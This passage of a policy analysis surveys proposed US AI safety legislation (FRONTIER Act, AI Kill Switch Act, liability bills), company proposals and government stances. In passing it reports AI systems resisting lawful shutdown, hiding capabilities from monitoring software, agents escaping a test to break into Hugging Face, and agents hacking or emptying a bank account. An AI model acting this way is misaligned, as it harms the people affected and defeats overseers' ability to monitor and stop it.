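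The most serious dispute was over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The sponsors planned to bring the main duties of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and let state attorneys general keep enforcing them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

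In July the sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties, each of which includes those before it:

- Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety plan that meets federal minimum requirements. An independent auditor checks each year that they do.
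- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire one of the licensed verifiers described in the previous section, who can see unredacted records at any time.

The verifier judges whether the company's precautions are good enough, a judgment the state laws mostly leave to the company. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises this use of a verifier because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law.

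However, the U.S. House of Representatives bill sets a fairly weak test. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In the running example, the expected harm is $2 billion, so a model worth $5 billion to society would pass without the precaution that halves the risk. Strict liability would lead a company that could pay for all the harm to take that precaution, and a risk ceiling of 0.1% would require it.

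The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. It would preserve generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary tort law. Since the ban doesn't mention liability, a state could probably still pass the kind of statute Weil wants.

Trahan has since moved away from this part of the bill. The version described in a summary published on 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan had not released its text by the end of November.

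### Who could switch a model off?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the department. The department could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a final order lasting up to 90 days, which it could renew only after a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the department would have to justify the order, whereas Tegmark would put the burden of proof on the company.

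The power would cover models still in training, so it would supply the legal authority that Winter and Bullock's plan lacks.

The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require companies to keep the ability to cut off users, stop a system from running or shut it down entirely. Companies would have 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

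The department could issue an order only after an incident, but the incident wouldn't have to hurt anyone. It could be a system resisting a lawful shutdown or hiding what it could do from the software monitoring it. The bill would therefore let officials act on some warning signs even when there was no injury for a court to compensate.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but the model would still have been unreleased.

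The revenue threshold creates a similar problem. The bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If that revenue must come from a particular system, the bill wouldn't cover a new model in its first year, and the company may have replaced the model by the end of that year. The department could correct this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

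The fines alone wouldn't force a company to obey. OpenAI takes in $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, so it could pay fines of $20 million a day and keep its systems running. Two other threats are likely to matter more than the fines. The FRONTIER Act adds the threat of prosecution for wilful violations, and under the Kill Switch Act the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene.

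Both bills are still in committee, and if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to start again. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was also referred to the Science Committee. The Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends, and will join the leadership of the new Democratic majority in January.

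A Senate bill from September 2025, sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to licensing. Developers would have to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before release, according to Reason (2025). Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support the bill a year later.

### The push for liability in Congress

Hawley has also led the Senate's push for liability. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, he argued that the people who made an AI agent should be responsible if it crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his plan to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The plan would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users whose agents hack.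 By the next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, for which developers can already be liable. A rule about reckless design would therefore add little to their incentives unless it also covered losses that negligence law excludes or clarified who is responsible.

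Criminal penalties could add more, but Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that prosecutors often have to prove intent, a requirement legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Some members of Congress have drafted liability rules for AI. The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would apply product liability law to AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would let private individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue over defective design, missing warnings or unreasonably dangerous systems. A draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims and override state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

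On 7 October Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill is meant to help people like the victim in the first section, whose bank account an AI agent empties. Trahan therefore supports both licensed verifiers and easier lawsuits.

On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" risks from AI, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

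None of these liability proposals appears to include Weil's central idea of charging a developer for a catastrophe that nearly happened.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI published a plan for federal law, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), in the same week as the June draft. The plan has three parts, none of which concerns liability: a national framework based on the state laws, a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a wider programme to prepare the country for AI-related threats. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the first part as "reverse federalism", because Congress would adopt rules that states had already worked out. OpenAI would then have one set of duties, similar to those it already has in California.

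Anthropic has gone further by drafting a bill and lobbying for it. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The danger would have to come from a specified cause, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each company. The company could pay its evaluators as long as the payment didn't affect their independence.

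Critics called the proposal autocratic. They said it would let technology companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths and put a price on human life, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Anthropic answered that the bill reflects proposals the company has made publicly since June, which it called "sensible policies".

The objection rests partly on a misreading of the threshold. The numbers describe how large a disaster the model might cause, so the government wouldn't have to wait for 50 casualties before acting. California's law and the FRONTIER Act use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic didn't invent the numbers. There is also a reasonable case for setting the threshold this high. A leading developer could pay $1 billion in damages, so the threat of lawsuits can still give it a reason to prevent smaller accidents.

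A better objection is that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only federal agency able to stop a model. (The FRONTIER Act has a similar restriction.) If the department's leaders opposed regulation, they could choose not to use that power. Anthropic's reply doesn't address this.

### Where the American and British governments stand

President Trump has mostly opposed new rules. In December 2025 he signed an executive order meant to restrict state regulation of AI. He called the White House safety accord of September 2026 "morally binding", Roll Call reports. In November he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, but later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

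The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

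This policy depends on existing cybersecurity and product liability laws, but legal experts told Eastland that these may not let the federal government hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Few precedents show how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. Relying on liability is also odd because the administration opposes the kind of legislation that would make verdicts more predictable.

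The British government puts more emphasis on keeping people in control but hasn't yet proposed a binding law. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always control AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants these international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee asked for in September.

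Lawmakers have relied mostly on disclosure. It is the main duty in all three state laws, and even the EU's safety requirements rely heavily on developers assessing and documenting their own risks. Lawsuits address much of the harm AI causes, mostly under laws that predate the technology. Of the laws in the table already in force, only the EU's lets officials take a dangerous model off the market, but it doesn't let them stop a company from training one.
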